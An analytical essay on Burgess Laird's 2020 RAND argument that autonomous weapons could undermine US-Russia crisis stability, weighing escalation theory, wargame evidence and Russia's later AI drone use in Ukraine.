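# Burgess Laird on autonomous weapons and crisis stability between the United States and Russia

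## Laird's essay and the ideas it depends on

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon intended to select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Armed forces want such weapons mainly because machines can react faster than people and can keep fighting when an enemy cuts their radio links. Analysts of nuclear strategy are concerned with how these weapons would affect a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states that would both rather avoid war.

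Burgess Laird, a defence researcher at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit American research institute, applied that concern to the United States and Russia. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, Laird (2020) argued that developing and posturing AWS (deciding where they stand, how ready they are and what an opponent can see of them) would probably make it harder to keep a crisis between the two countries from becoming a war, and to keep a war from escalating, possibly to nuclear use. Russia Matters, a website on Russian affairs, published the essay on 2 June 2020, and RAND reposted it a day later. In this short essay, Laird proposes no treaty, hotline or technical safeguard, and asks only that policymakers consider, while the weapons are still at an early stage, whether the military advantages they hope for are worth the risks.

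Laird came to the subject from defence planning, and uses the label "defense strategist and force planner" in *War Control* (2017), a study of Chinese military writings on escalation. Laird spent more than six years as an analyst in the Pentagon's policy office and held senior posts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, the consultancy Hicks & Associates and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Laird also advised the commission that reviewed the American nuclear posture for Congress in 2009. That year the Carnegie Council published Laird's article on the obstacles to President Obama's plans for nuclear abolition. Laird was one of nine authors of RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published early in 2020, which describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that no player had intended. In the June essay, Laird extends this concern to Russia.

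### Crisis stability and escalation

Fink (2019), in *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, describes a crisis as a point between peace and war. Governments issue threats, move forces and raise alert levels while their diplomats look for a settlement. The routine steps armed forces take to prepare for a possible war can undercut the political steps meant to prevent it.

Crisis stability is the degree to which mutual deterrence between dangerous adversaries holds during a confrontation. Laird takes this definition from Forrest Morgan, a RAND colleague and 27-year US Air Force veteran. Deterrence holds as long as each side expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking. It held in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy resisted military pressure for air strikes or an invasion and Khrushchev backed away from war.

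Morgan describes the purpose of crisis stability as letting a state "avoid war without backing down" on interests that matter to it, which places conflicting demands on its forces. In *Crisis Stability and Long-Range Strike*, Morgan (2013) wrote that the United States must deter aggression without implying that an attack is imminent, and must also limit its own vulnerability to surprise attack. A force that looks weak fails to deter aggression, while one that looks poised to attack may frighten the other side into preemption, which means striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to strike. Powerful weapons left exposed within the enemy's reach also give the enemy a reason to hit them early. Morgan compared strike fighters, bombers and missiles on this basis. According to a summary reprinted by the website DefenceTalk, the criteria were potency, vulnerability to surprise attack,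 flexibility, responsiveness and the ability to convey the intended message.

Fink defines crisis stability a little differently, as a state in which the parties have no incentive to preempt or escalate, and which mutual confidence can produce as well as mutual deterrence. Most American and Soviet experts of the Cold War used a narrower concept, "first strike stability", which concerned only strategic nuclear forces. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found that it depended more on the types of nuclear forces and how the superpowers postured them than on their overall numbers, so cuts alone could even reduce stability. Laird keeps the emphasis on posture and extends it to conventional weapons. Laird also has less to prove under Morgan's definition than under Fink's. If stability is a matter of degree, Laird has to show only that AWS would reduce it,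 not that they would make a stable crisis unstable.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Morgan, Mueller and colleagues (2008), in *Dangerous Thresholds*, add a condition: the increase has to cross a threshold that at least one of the participants considers significant. Such thresholds exist only in people's minds, and the two sides may not place them at the same point. The usual classification therefore turns on what the actor intended, and Morgan (2012), in *Dancing with the Bear*, gives historical cases of each type:

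- Escalation is deliberate when the actor intends it. Between 1965 and 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder partly to signal that worse would follow if Hanoi did not change course.
- It is inadvertent when an intended act crosses a line the actor did not see. In 1995 NATO planners sent stealth fighters and Tomahawk cruise missiles against dense Serbian air defences in Bosnia because those weapons were available and suited to the job, and Serbian leaders took their use for a major escalation.
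- It is accidental when the act itself was unintended. German aircraft bombed London by mistake on 24 August 1940, Britain hit Berlin the following night, and some historians think this helped to bring on the Blitz (others think that Hitler would soon have turned on London anyway).

Threats can deter only deliberate escalation, because they cannot stop a government from taking a step that it does not know is escalatory or never meant to take. Morgan recommends learning the adversary's thresholds and making one's own known to prevent inadvertent escalation, and training, clear rules of engagement and firm command to prevent accidents. Laird does not sort the dangers of AWS into these three categories in the essay, although *War Control* faults Chinese strategists for overlooking inadvertent and accidental escalation. The Bosnian case is probably the nearest precedent for what Laird fears from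 AWS, since the planners there chose advanced weapons for purely operational reasons and the other side drew a political conclusion.

Morgan, Mueller and colleagues also consider it almost axiomatic that people, rather than weapons, escalate conflicts. But they add that any technology that lets a force fight faster, at longer range and more lethally will also let it cross thresholds faster.

### What autonomy offers a commander

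Laird presents the advantages of autonomous weapons mostly as beliefs held by American military planners, and twice calls them hopes. The Pentagon wants to use AI and robotics, along with hypersonic and directed-energy weapons, to offset the capabilities China and Russia have built over two decades to keep American forces out of a region. China's military has similar ambitions and fears falling a generation behind.

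The first advantage is speed. Military writers describe combat as a contest between decision cycles, usually called OODA loops. The Heritage Foundation's *Joint Force Experimentation for Great-Power Competition* expands the acronym as observe, orient, decide, act. A force is "inside" its enemy's loop when it completes the cycle faster than the enemy can. If a group of attacking drones changes direction before the defending commander has worked out where the last attack came from, every order the commander gives will respond to a situation that has already passed. Planners expect AWS to make thousands of complex, coordinated decisions at machine speed, which no crewed force could match.

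AWS should also be harder to disrupt. Today's remotely piloted drones depend on a communications link with a distant crew. The link introduces delay, and an enemy can jam it. A weapon that can operate on its own does not need the link. Laird thinks this could give armed forces a combination of stealth, agility, persistence and survivability that they have not had since the early days of stealth aircraft, and perhaps not even then.

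A RAND experiment published on 29 December 2020, almost seven months after the essay, is relevant to this claim. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) rewrote the rules and engagement statistics of a commercial tabletop wargame to include robotic combat vehicles, some remotely operated and some fully autonomous, as well as crewed vehicles with AI to help the crews follow the battle. The new rules also covered these systems' weaknesses, including vulnerability to jamming and other countermeasures. Players fought company-level engagements between American and Russian ground forces, once in a baseline game and once with the AI-enabled systems, and discussed the vehicles' strengths and limits as they played.

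Compared with both the fully autonomous and the crewed vehicles, the remotely operated vehicles in the game had distinct disadvantages that an opponent could easily exploit. Autonomous and crewed vehicles do not need a link to a distant driver, so the result fits what Laird says about jamming. The game supports autonomy over remote control, but on this point it gives no reason to prefer an autonomous vehicle to a crewed one.

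As evidence the experiment is modest. The designers had written the effects of jamming into the rules, so the players were partly discovering the consequences of an assumption. There were only two games, on land and on a small scale, with nothing resembling the swarms that Laird describes. Tarraf and colleagues present the work chiefly as a demonstration that such games can help operators and engineers to agree on what a new system should do, and they note that both the play and the modelling of AI could be more realistic. (Tarraf and colleagues (2025) later published the experiment in *The Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation*.)

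Swarms are the third advantage. Planners envisage hundreds or thousands of small, fairly cheap vehicles with on-board computing and networked sensors, which would adjust their movements to one another and to the enemy without waiting for orders. Laird credits the defence analyst Paul Scharre with the point that this would return mass to the battlefield, letting commanders win by numbers again because the loss of any one vehicle would hardly matter. Players in the RAND game also treated their robotic vehicles largely as expendable, sending them ahead as armed scouts and often using them openly as bait. American planners expect the combination of mass, coordination and speed to be decisive against an opponent without similar weapons.

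AWS would also reduce casualties, as remotely piloted drones already do. They would not need the large rotating teams of trained pilots and operators that those drones require, a cost that Laird says people often overlook. If autonomy spread to logistics, battlefield medicine, cybersecurity and training, savings could grow and armed forces might shrink.

### From advantage to risk

Laird is sceptical of claims that AI will transform war. The essay opens by criticising exaggerated forecasts, chiefly President Putin's 2017 declaration that the leader in artificial intelligence will rule the world. Laird writes that, except in the case of nuclear weapons, past predictions that a new technology would revolutionise warfare give good reason for scepticism, and that AWS should be treated the same way. This scepticism does little damage to the argument, because several of the dangers arise from what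 an adversary believes about the weapons. A government that expects a devastating attack may act on that expectation even if the swarm would have performed poorly. Laird is not wholly consistent, though, and later calls AWS a "qualitatively new capability" when explaining why they would alarm Russian leaders.

Laird's argument depends on a conflict between what wins battles and what keeps a crisis under control. He draws on Alexander George, a scholar of international relations who studied how governments had handled Cold War crises. George observed that commanders want to seize the initiative, raise readiness and protect their forces, while political leaders in a crisis need to control events before major escalation. Fink lists seven requirements that George set for managing a crisis, including strict political control over military movements, a slower tempo of military activity, no signals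 that suggest preparation for large-scale war, and a way out that the opponent can accept.

Given that list, some selling points of AWS look like risks. Weapons bought for their speed make it harder to slow the tempo, and headquarters may be unable to call back a weapon that works without a link to it. A swarm large enough to overwhelm an air-defence network will also look much like preparation for a large war to the people who rely on that network. For Laird, the danger comes from the weapons working as their designers intend, though a malfunction could add to it. The savings in lives and staff play no part in his four pathways.

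Laird says that AWS could undermine stability in a number of ways and picks out four:

1. A state facing AWS may fear a sudden and crippling attack, and that fear could push it to preempt in a crisis or, once at war, to escalate, possibly to nuclear use.
2. When fighting moves faster than political decision-making, leaders could run out of time to exchange messages and weigh diplomatic ways out, and so lose control of escalation.
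3. Russian leaders are likely to see American AWS as strengthening a capacity for conventional counterforce, which means using non-nuclear weapons to destroy or weaken an adversary's nuclear forces or the systems they depend on, and they might use nuclear weapons while they still could.
4. AWS could defeat attempts at signalling, the use of military moves or messages to show resolve or restraint, because software written to exploit every tactical opening might treat a deliberate lull as a chance to attack.

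## How machine speed and misread signals could cause escalation

### Fear of a sudden attack

A government in a crisis has to judge whether its opponent is about to attack, usually on poor evidence. In Laird's first pathway to escalation, autonomous weapons make waiting more dangerous, because a state might lose much of its force before it had proof of an attack. Laird thinks that just moving these weapons into position could create this fear and pressure to strike first.

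A short calculation gives an idea of how strong that pressure would be. (The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Laird.) Let N be the value a state places on avoiding war, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, S the value of a war in which the opponent does, and p the state's estimate of the chance that the opponent will strike. Striking first yields F. Waiting yields N if the opponent holds back and S if it attacks, or (1 − p)N + pS on average. The state does better by preempting when F is larger than that average, which means when

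p > (N − F)/(N − S)

| Situation | N | F | S | The state preempts if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | −60 | −100 | 0.60 |
| AWS make it worse to be struck first | 0 | −60 | −150 | 0.40 |
| Survivable forces soften the opponent's first blow | 0 | −60 | −65 | 0.92 |
| The opponent's AWS are powerful but would survive a first strike | 0 | −90 | −150 | 0.60 |

A government that sees a 50 per cent chance of attack waits in the baseline case but strikes once AWS have made being hit worse. This is a simple version of Laird's claim. A government that sees a 10 per cent chance waits in every row of the table, so AWS would change the decision only in a crisis that was already severe. They would also matter much less to a state whose forces could survive a first strike.

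Each government's estimate p of the chance of an attack would probably rise, because it would know that the other had more reason to strike early. Shorter warning also leaves less time for reassuring intelligence to arrive and lower the estimate.

The last row poses a problem for Laird's argument. Preemption makes sense only if it destroys something that matters, and a large, dispersed swarm of cheap vehicles may be a poor target. Laird lists survivability as an advantage of AWS but doesn't consider whether it would weaken the case for striking them first. The pressure to preempt would be greatest if the swarm depended on a few exposed airfields, ships or command posts.

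### When fighting outruns political decisions

Laird's second pathway rests on the conflict George saw between winning battles and controlling a crisis. *Presidential Control of Force* (George, 1967), a paper on the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis, opens with Clemenceau's saying that war is too important to leave to the generals and de Gaulle's that politics is too serious to leave to the politicians. George called each a dangerous half-truth.

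A commander who pauses gives the enemy time to regroup and may lose soldiers as a result, but a political leader may need that pause so that the opponent can receive a message, consult and reply. In October 1962 Kennedy had six days between learning of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing a naval quarantine. An order to keep striking while the enemy is in disarray could be sound tactics and still remove the only chance of a settlement.

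AWS would shorten or remove such pauses, so an offer of talks might concern a situation that no longer exists. Laird points out that getting inside the OODA loop of Iraq or Serbia is very different from getting inside that of a nuclear-armed state. Iraq and Serbia could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so paralysing their leaders carried little risk for the United States. In a war with Russia, American leaders would need the Kremlin to still be able to decide to stop fighting.

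Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, compares the danger to "flash crashes" on Wall Street, in which trading programs are thought to have set off rounds of selling in one another too fast for people to notice. Opposing autonomous weapons might provoke one another in a similar way, and commanders could not be certain when their own weapons would fire first. The comparison fits a local clash better than a whole war, because sell orders cross a market almost instantly, while drones have to fly to their targets and eventually run out of ammunition. Leaders could therefore lose control of the first engagement and still have some time to decide whether to open another front.

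Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging-capabilities policy from 2022 to 2024, is sceptical about AI's dangers but takes the problem of speed seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which weighs both sides of the debate, Horowitz (2026) writes that governments may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. That fear could tempt them to authorise local commanders in advance to use those weapons, or to plan to launch on warning of an attack. Haste also makes people rely on intuition when they need to deliberate.

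### Signals that machines misread

In Laird's fourth pathway, AWS exploit a lull that the other side meant as restraint. This pathway would exist even if events moved slowly enough for diplomacy. AWS could also mistake a show of resolve, such as moving forces forward, for preparation for an imminent attack. Laird concedes that people find such signals hard to interpret even without machines involved.

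The essay attributes both errors to the weapons themselves. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the RAND report that Laird co-wrote, makes a useful distinction between systems that are "autonomous at rest", such as software that advises commanders, and those "autonomous in motion", such as drones. A drone could certainly press an attack during a lull, but warning and planning software is more likely to be used to judge whether a mobilisation means resolve or war. Laird's argument therefore applies to more than AWS, and a ban on the weapons would leave part of the problem in place.

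### The RAND wargame

The same report describes the wargame that comes closest to testing these ideas. The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, outlined the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In it, China had become the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every country had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would lead to escalation at the same speed.

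The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, has published a move-by-move account:

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system. The attack achieved little because the carrier was not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan held large exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
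3. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their autonomous aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game.
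6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

Wong recalled that the game's designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. The first human deaths "really raised the temperature", and the game changed after that.

RAND's summary reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The moves in the game support Laird's worry about misread signals more clearly than the claim about speed. An AI chose a blockade so limited that its opponents could not interpret it, and China may have thought that attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. But the allies escalated deliberately when they sank the submarine, having decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable.

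Players also signalled commitment by switching systems to a more autonomous mode. In principle this works like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, since a leader who has given up control cannot be talked out of a threat. But the opponent has to notice the switch, and outside observers cannot see how much autonomy a weapon has. That may be one reason the fully autonomous missile defences made so little impression on China, although the players may simply have thought a defensive system unthreatening.

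RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a government that puts its own people at risk has more to lose by backing down. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) described drone wargames in which players sometimes picked a crewed bomber over a similar uncrewed one to show "skin in the game", and many asked to send both. Yet according to RAND, allies may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to their security.

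The RAND analysts concluded from how each side had divided work between people and machines that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, roughly the American and Japanese arrangement. It is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. But the safer arrangement left the allies reacting while China chose when to escalate.

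One game cannot show how likely any of this is. Other players might have ignored the blockade, and the designers did not run the same crisis without autonomous systems to see whether it would have escalated anyway. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, suggests that a game played only once or twice is valuable partly for how and why the players reach their decisions. By that standard the RAND game is useful, because it identified a plausible mistake (treating attacks on uncrewed targets as minor) that Laird's essay does not mention. But it gives the essay little independent support, because Laird helped write the report and the crisis in the game involved China, not Russia.

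### Games with a comparison group

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran two tabletop exercises that did include a comparison, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised "Green State", which was defending its ally Orange State against Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups, only one of which knew how far Purple had built AI into its national security system. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the researchers had scripted to become steadily more violent.

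In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The average severity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level of response ten times, compared with four times in the other group. The players without that knowledge preferred moderate moves that would test their rival's strength. Ratings of the risk of nuclear escalation did not differ significantly in the second or third round, even after Purple had struck Green's early-warning radars and satellites.

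The exception was the conventional response in round three. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to preserve a way out. The others struck harder, but stayed below the nuclear threshold, because they thought a strong blow might end the crisis.

The results are weaker evidence than CSIS suggests against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Purple had AI in both versions, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI, not the effect of having it. Purple would have escalated whatever the players did, so the experiment could not test for escalation spirals, and nobody had to make decisions at machine speed. With 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects, and one significant difference among several comparisons could be due to chance. Still, uncertainty about an opponent's AI made experienced officials more aggressive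 once fighting had begun, which fits the logic of preemption fairly well.

Some players worried that Purple's warning software would misclassify extra reconnaissance flights as preparations to attack, but they expected direct talks between leaders to reduce the danger. The researchers add that wars are rare, so software trained on past behaviour should be unlikely to predict one from routine surveillance. That rarity also means real warning systems would have few genuine attacks to learn from, and Horowitz notes that developers would have to train them on simulated data, which would raise the risk of error.

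RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, examines a route to war that Laird leaves out. In its game-theoretic model, major powers confront each other over a third country. Autonomous weapons could make attacking that country more attractive by improving the odds of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would be marginal. A state could start such a war because it saw an opportunity, even if it did not fear a surprise attack.

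The dissertation also found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Moral arguments had the most influence. This counts against the idea that robots would make war popular by sparing soldiers, although the Kremlin need not follow public opinion. The dissertation advises the United States to invest in technology that improves its chances of winning and makes mobilisation cheaper, so that its promises to defend others are more credible. Laird would presumably worry that the same investments could look to Moscow like preparations for a fast, decisive attack.

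### Reasons to expect restraint

The best evidence against Laird concerns how states respond to losing an uncrewed machine. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, gave national security professionals a scenario in which an adversary had shot down an American aircraft, and randomly varied whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew. The results supported "remote-controlled restraint", Lin-Greenberg's term for the idea that drones limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft cannot. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) describes the same restraint in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone while tension was high and no war followed. Leys contrasts the outcry over Iran's detention of ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December.

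A claim of malfunction might also help avoid escalation. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence system shooting down a Turkish jet and Moscow blaming the software. NATO governments that did not want a war could accept this explanation, whether or not it was true. But they could also decide that their credibility required retaliation.

But forces may take more risks if they expect restraint after the loss of a machine. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a summary of research for the US Navy, found that uncrewed systems reduce the pressure to retaliate but make forces more willing to use them provocatively or to attack them. Leys expects crises over disputed territory to become "more likely but less dangerous". They would be less dangerous only while losses were limited to uncrewed systems. In the RAND game, attacks on uncrewed targets led within a few moves to the sinking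 of a crewed submarine. The drones in Lin-Greenberg's experiment were remotely piloted, so the results are little evidence of how a government would react if an autonomous weapon killed its soldiers.

Horowitz argues that AI might also give leaders more time, because software that recognised a missile launch sooner would leave them longer to check the warning and think. This is a good answer to claims about AI in general but a weaker one to Laird, since a country with better sensors can still face a faster attack. Whether its leaders end up with more time depends on whether detection or attack speeds up more. Horowitz also observes that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so even a rapid loss need not undermine deterrence, though he allows that this argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

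Horowitz sees confidence in second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's attack, as the deciding factor. The more confident a state is in these forces, the less reason it has to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. The preemption table is consistent with this view, since a state that can survive a first strike needs to be almost certain before it strikes preemptively.

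### Would commanders leave the machines unchecked?

Laird's argument about signalling assumes that autonomous weapons would act on every opportunity and that nobody could stop them in time. Laird presents the first assumption as a condition and says that leaders might cede decisions "willingly or unwillingly", but never argues that armed forces would build or use the weapons this way. Horowitz gives reasons to doubt that they would, since militaries want weapons that work and stay under their control, and leaders dislike limiting their own options. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. However, most of this evidence concerns nuclear weapons, where caution is greatest.

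Commanders have already accepted more autonomy in conventional defence. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can engage incoming missiles automatically, because a ship could be lost while a sailor considered whether to fire. Such a gun poses little risk of escalation because it has a short range and a narrow set of targets, but the case for automatic fire applies to any fight in which the slower side loses. Attitudes may also differ between countries. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* suggests that Russian leaders might endorse fully autonomous systems if they became feasible.

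Human oversight can also fail even when it is formally in place. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, although humans were in the loop. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) attributes this partly to automation that left the operators without a proper understanding of what the system was doing. Horowitz cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse on a monitoring task than people with no aid. He expects overconfidence in automation to be most dangerous early in a technology's life, before users have learned its limits.

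Limits on autonomous weapons would reduce some of the dangers Laird describes more than others. A rule against pursuing a retreating enemy, or a requirement for fresh authorisation after a set time, would make a swarm less likely to exploit a lull and might slow a local clash. Either measure would do much less to ease the fear of sudden attack, because an opponent cannot inspect the software and would have to assume that the owner could remove the restriction overnight.

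The hardest case is a weapon that has lost contact with its owner, since AWS are meant to keep fighting in those conditions. Leys imagines a war in which the United States orders autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet, and each side then destroys much of the other's satellite network. Two weeks later the governments agree to a ceasefire. One submersible, still out of contact, sinks a Chinese cruiser, and American officials have to admit that they cannot call off the rest. China breaks off the talks. A built-in time limit could have prevented the sinking, but only if commanders had been willing to let their weapons stop fighting during the war.

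## How Russia might respond to American autonomous weapons

### Laird's forecast

Laird did not expect Russia to compete in building autonomous weapons, and so worried mostly about American ones. Russian officials were enthusiastic about the technology. In April 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the Pentagon research agency DARPA, told a state news agency that robotic "brothers" would gradually replace living soldiers. But Western experts generally thought Russia was well behind the United States and China in AI, and much of its interest was in information warfare, which aims to damage another country's politics and society.

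Laird based the forecast partly on Russia's finances. The pandemic had pushed down the price of oil, and in mid-2020 economists expected Russia's economy to shrink by 5.5 per cent that year and unemployment to rise from 2.5 million to 8 million. Laird thought that depopulation and dependence on commodity exports would keep the federal budget tight for much longer. Another reason was that Russia had seldom responded to a rival's new weapon with one of the same kind since the Cold War.

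Laird therefore expected Moscow to give much higher priority to nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles (which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound) than to autonomous weapons. The analysts Vasily Kashin and Michael Raska had described the nuclear part of this policy as "countering the Third Offset Strategy with the First Offset Strategy". The first offset was America's reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s to make up for the larger Soviet army. The third was the Pentagon's turn to AI and robotics in the 2010s. Relying on nuclear weapons is the cheaper response for a country that already has a large arsenal of them.

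Laird considered it too early to say what kind of autonomous weapons Russia might nevertheless build, and he thought that trying to find out would probably be a waste of time.

### What Russia built instead, and as well

Laird's prediction about missiles was right. Russia first fired the air-launched Kinzhal in combat in March 2022, and the ship-launched Tsirkon had entered service by January 2023. In November 2024 Russia fired a new nuclear-capable ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In October 2025 President Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, both of which he had unveiled in the 2018 speech that Laird cites as the best example of the strategy. But Russia had started most of these programmes well before 2020, largely in response to American missile defences, so they are weak evidence of how it would react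 to autonomous weapons.

Laird's economic reasoning proved less accurate. Russia's economy shrank by about 3 per cent in 2020, but after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the government spent far more on its armed forces. It planned to spend 13.5 trillion roubles on defence in 2025, more than 6 per cent of GDP. The war also gave Russia a reason to want autonomy that had little to do with the United States, because Ukrainian jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot.

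By 2026 Russian officials were talking openly about autonomous attack. On 28 August the deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, told reporters that the army was making more use of first-person-view (FPV) drones with AI modules that can find and strike targets by themselves, according to Sputnik's *俄軍加大使用自行打擊目標的帶有人工智能無人機* (2026). FPV drones are small attack drones that a pilot normally steers through an onboard camera. On 5 December Putin said the armed forces were innovating "above all" with AI, both in commanding troops and in searching for new means of warfare, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин отметил использование ИИ в ВС России в процессах управления войсками* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Russian state, and neither man explained whether a person still has to approve the target.

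### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. In the opinion article *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) suggested that the strike may have been the first time Russia used a drone whose onboard AI made the whole targeting decision.

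The evidence comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. An operator apparently programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station. As it gets close, the drone uses its camera to look for objects it has been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks, and picks one to hit. The drone had been flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator. They also found an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer costing a few hundred dollars, which held images of the terrain and code showing what kinds of target the system had learned to attack.

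The drone had no antenna, so nobody was steering it, but a weapon flying to fixed coordinates would not need one either. The code is stronger evidence of autonomy, because it suggests that the drone was choosing among objects. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered computers were its own. It also reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of its target, so the three people probably died because the attack went wrong.

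News outlets repeated the story widely, but their coverage adds little evidence. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, for example, relies on the same investigation, which depends heavily on Ukrainian officials and specialists. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the published article did not picture the one that killed the three civilians. Better evidence of the capability predates the strike. On 3 July, in Channel 24's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, warned that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors did not pick them up. Yevkurov's statement in August supported the claim from the Russian side. The capability is therefore fairly well established, though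 the account of this attack rests mainly on one investigation.

### Cheap autonomy and coordinated swarms

These drones meet the definition of AWS, at least in the last part of their flight, but they are far less coordinated than the swarms Laird had in mind. Six drones that send no radio signals cannot share much information. They could perhaps keep one another in view with their cameras, but no published evidence shows them dividing up targets or reacting as a group.

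This simpler kind of autonomy is cheap. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, compares the guidance unit in the Kh-101 cruise missile with modern computers the size of a credit card. The Kh-101 unit weighs about 20 kilograms and has a 25-megahertz processor. The small computers can now do the same job of matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground, and more capable civilian modules can also recognise and classify targets. The study argues that even if the software were wrong a quarter of the time, Russia could compensate by using more weapons, because they are inexpensive.

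According to the study, autonomy suits Russia in particular because a remotely piloted drone needs a satellite network like Starlink or a long chain of radio relays to hit moving targets far behind the front, while a drone that searches for its own targets needs neither. Beskrestnov gives the example of a drone told to find a railway, follow it until it meets a train and attack the locomotive. In *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, an article for the Russian state outlet RT, Skubey (2026) quotes Beskrestnov as conceding that Russia has overtaken Ukraine in running neural networks on board drones. RT had an obvious motive to publicise the remark, but Beskrestnov, as a Ukrainian presidential adviser, had little reason to flatter Russia, though perhaps some reason to alarm Ukraine's allies.

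Russia has also created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Its defence minister announced the plan in December 2024, and the branch was formed in November 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), drawing on the work of the Polish analyst Ireneusz Kulesza, lists eight brigades with a known place in the chain of command and several more whose place is unclear. The branch is meant to centralise command and supply and to develop tactics. Its creation is evidence of a large commitment to uncrewed weapons, but it doesn't show how many of them are autonomous. People still fly most of them by remote control.

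Laird correctly predicted that Russia would invest in nuclear and hypersonic weapons and, so far, that it would not match the sophisticated swarms that American planners wanted. Dubow agrees that Russia lags in the most advanced AI and has concentrated on narrow military uses. But Laird was wrong to treat autonomous weapons as an expensive technology that a poor country would avoid. Russia adopted cheap ones for much the same reasons that Laird expected it to stay out. It had less money than its rivals and preferred to get around their strengths, such as satellite communications, rather than copy them.

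If Russia also fielded autonomous weapons, the dangers of misread signals and lost control would come from both sides' machines, whereas Laird mainly pictured Russia facing American ones. The difference in capability would still matter in Laird's third pathway, which depends on what American weapons could do to Russia's nuclear forces.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Laird thought this pathway should perhaps worry policymakers most. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge developed the argument for a war between the United States and China. In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, Talmadge (2017) argues that the danger is partly military, because an American conventional campaign could do real damage to China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and partly psychological, because Chinese leaders at war might take an especially pessimistic view of the damage. They could then reasonably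 fear that the United States was using conventional weapons to destroy China's nuclear forces or preparing a nuclear attack. Limited nuclear use might seem the least bad option, despite China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which Russia does not make.

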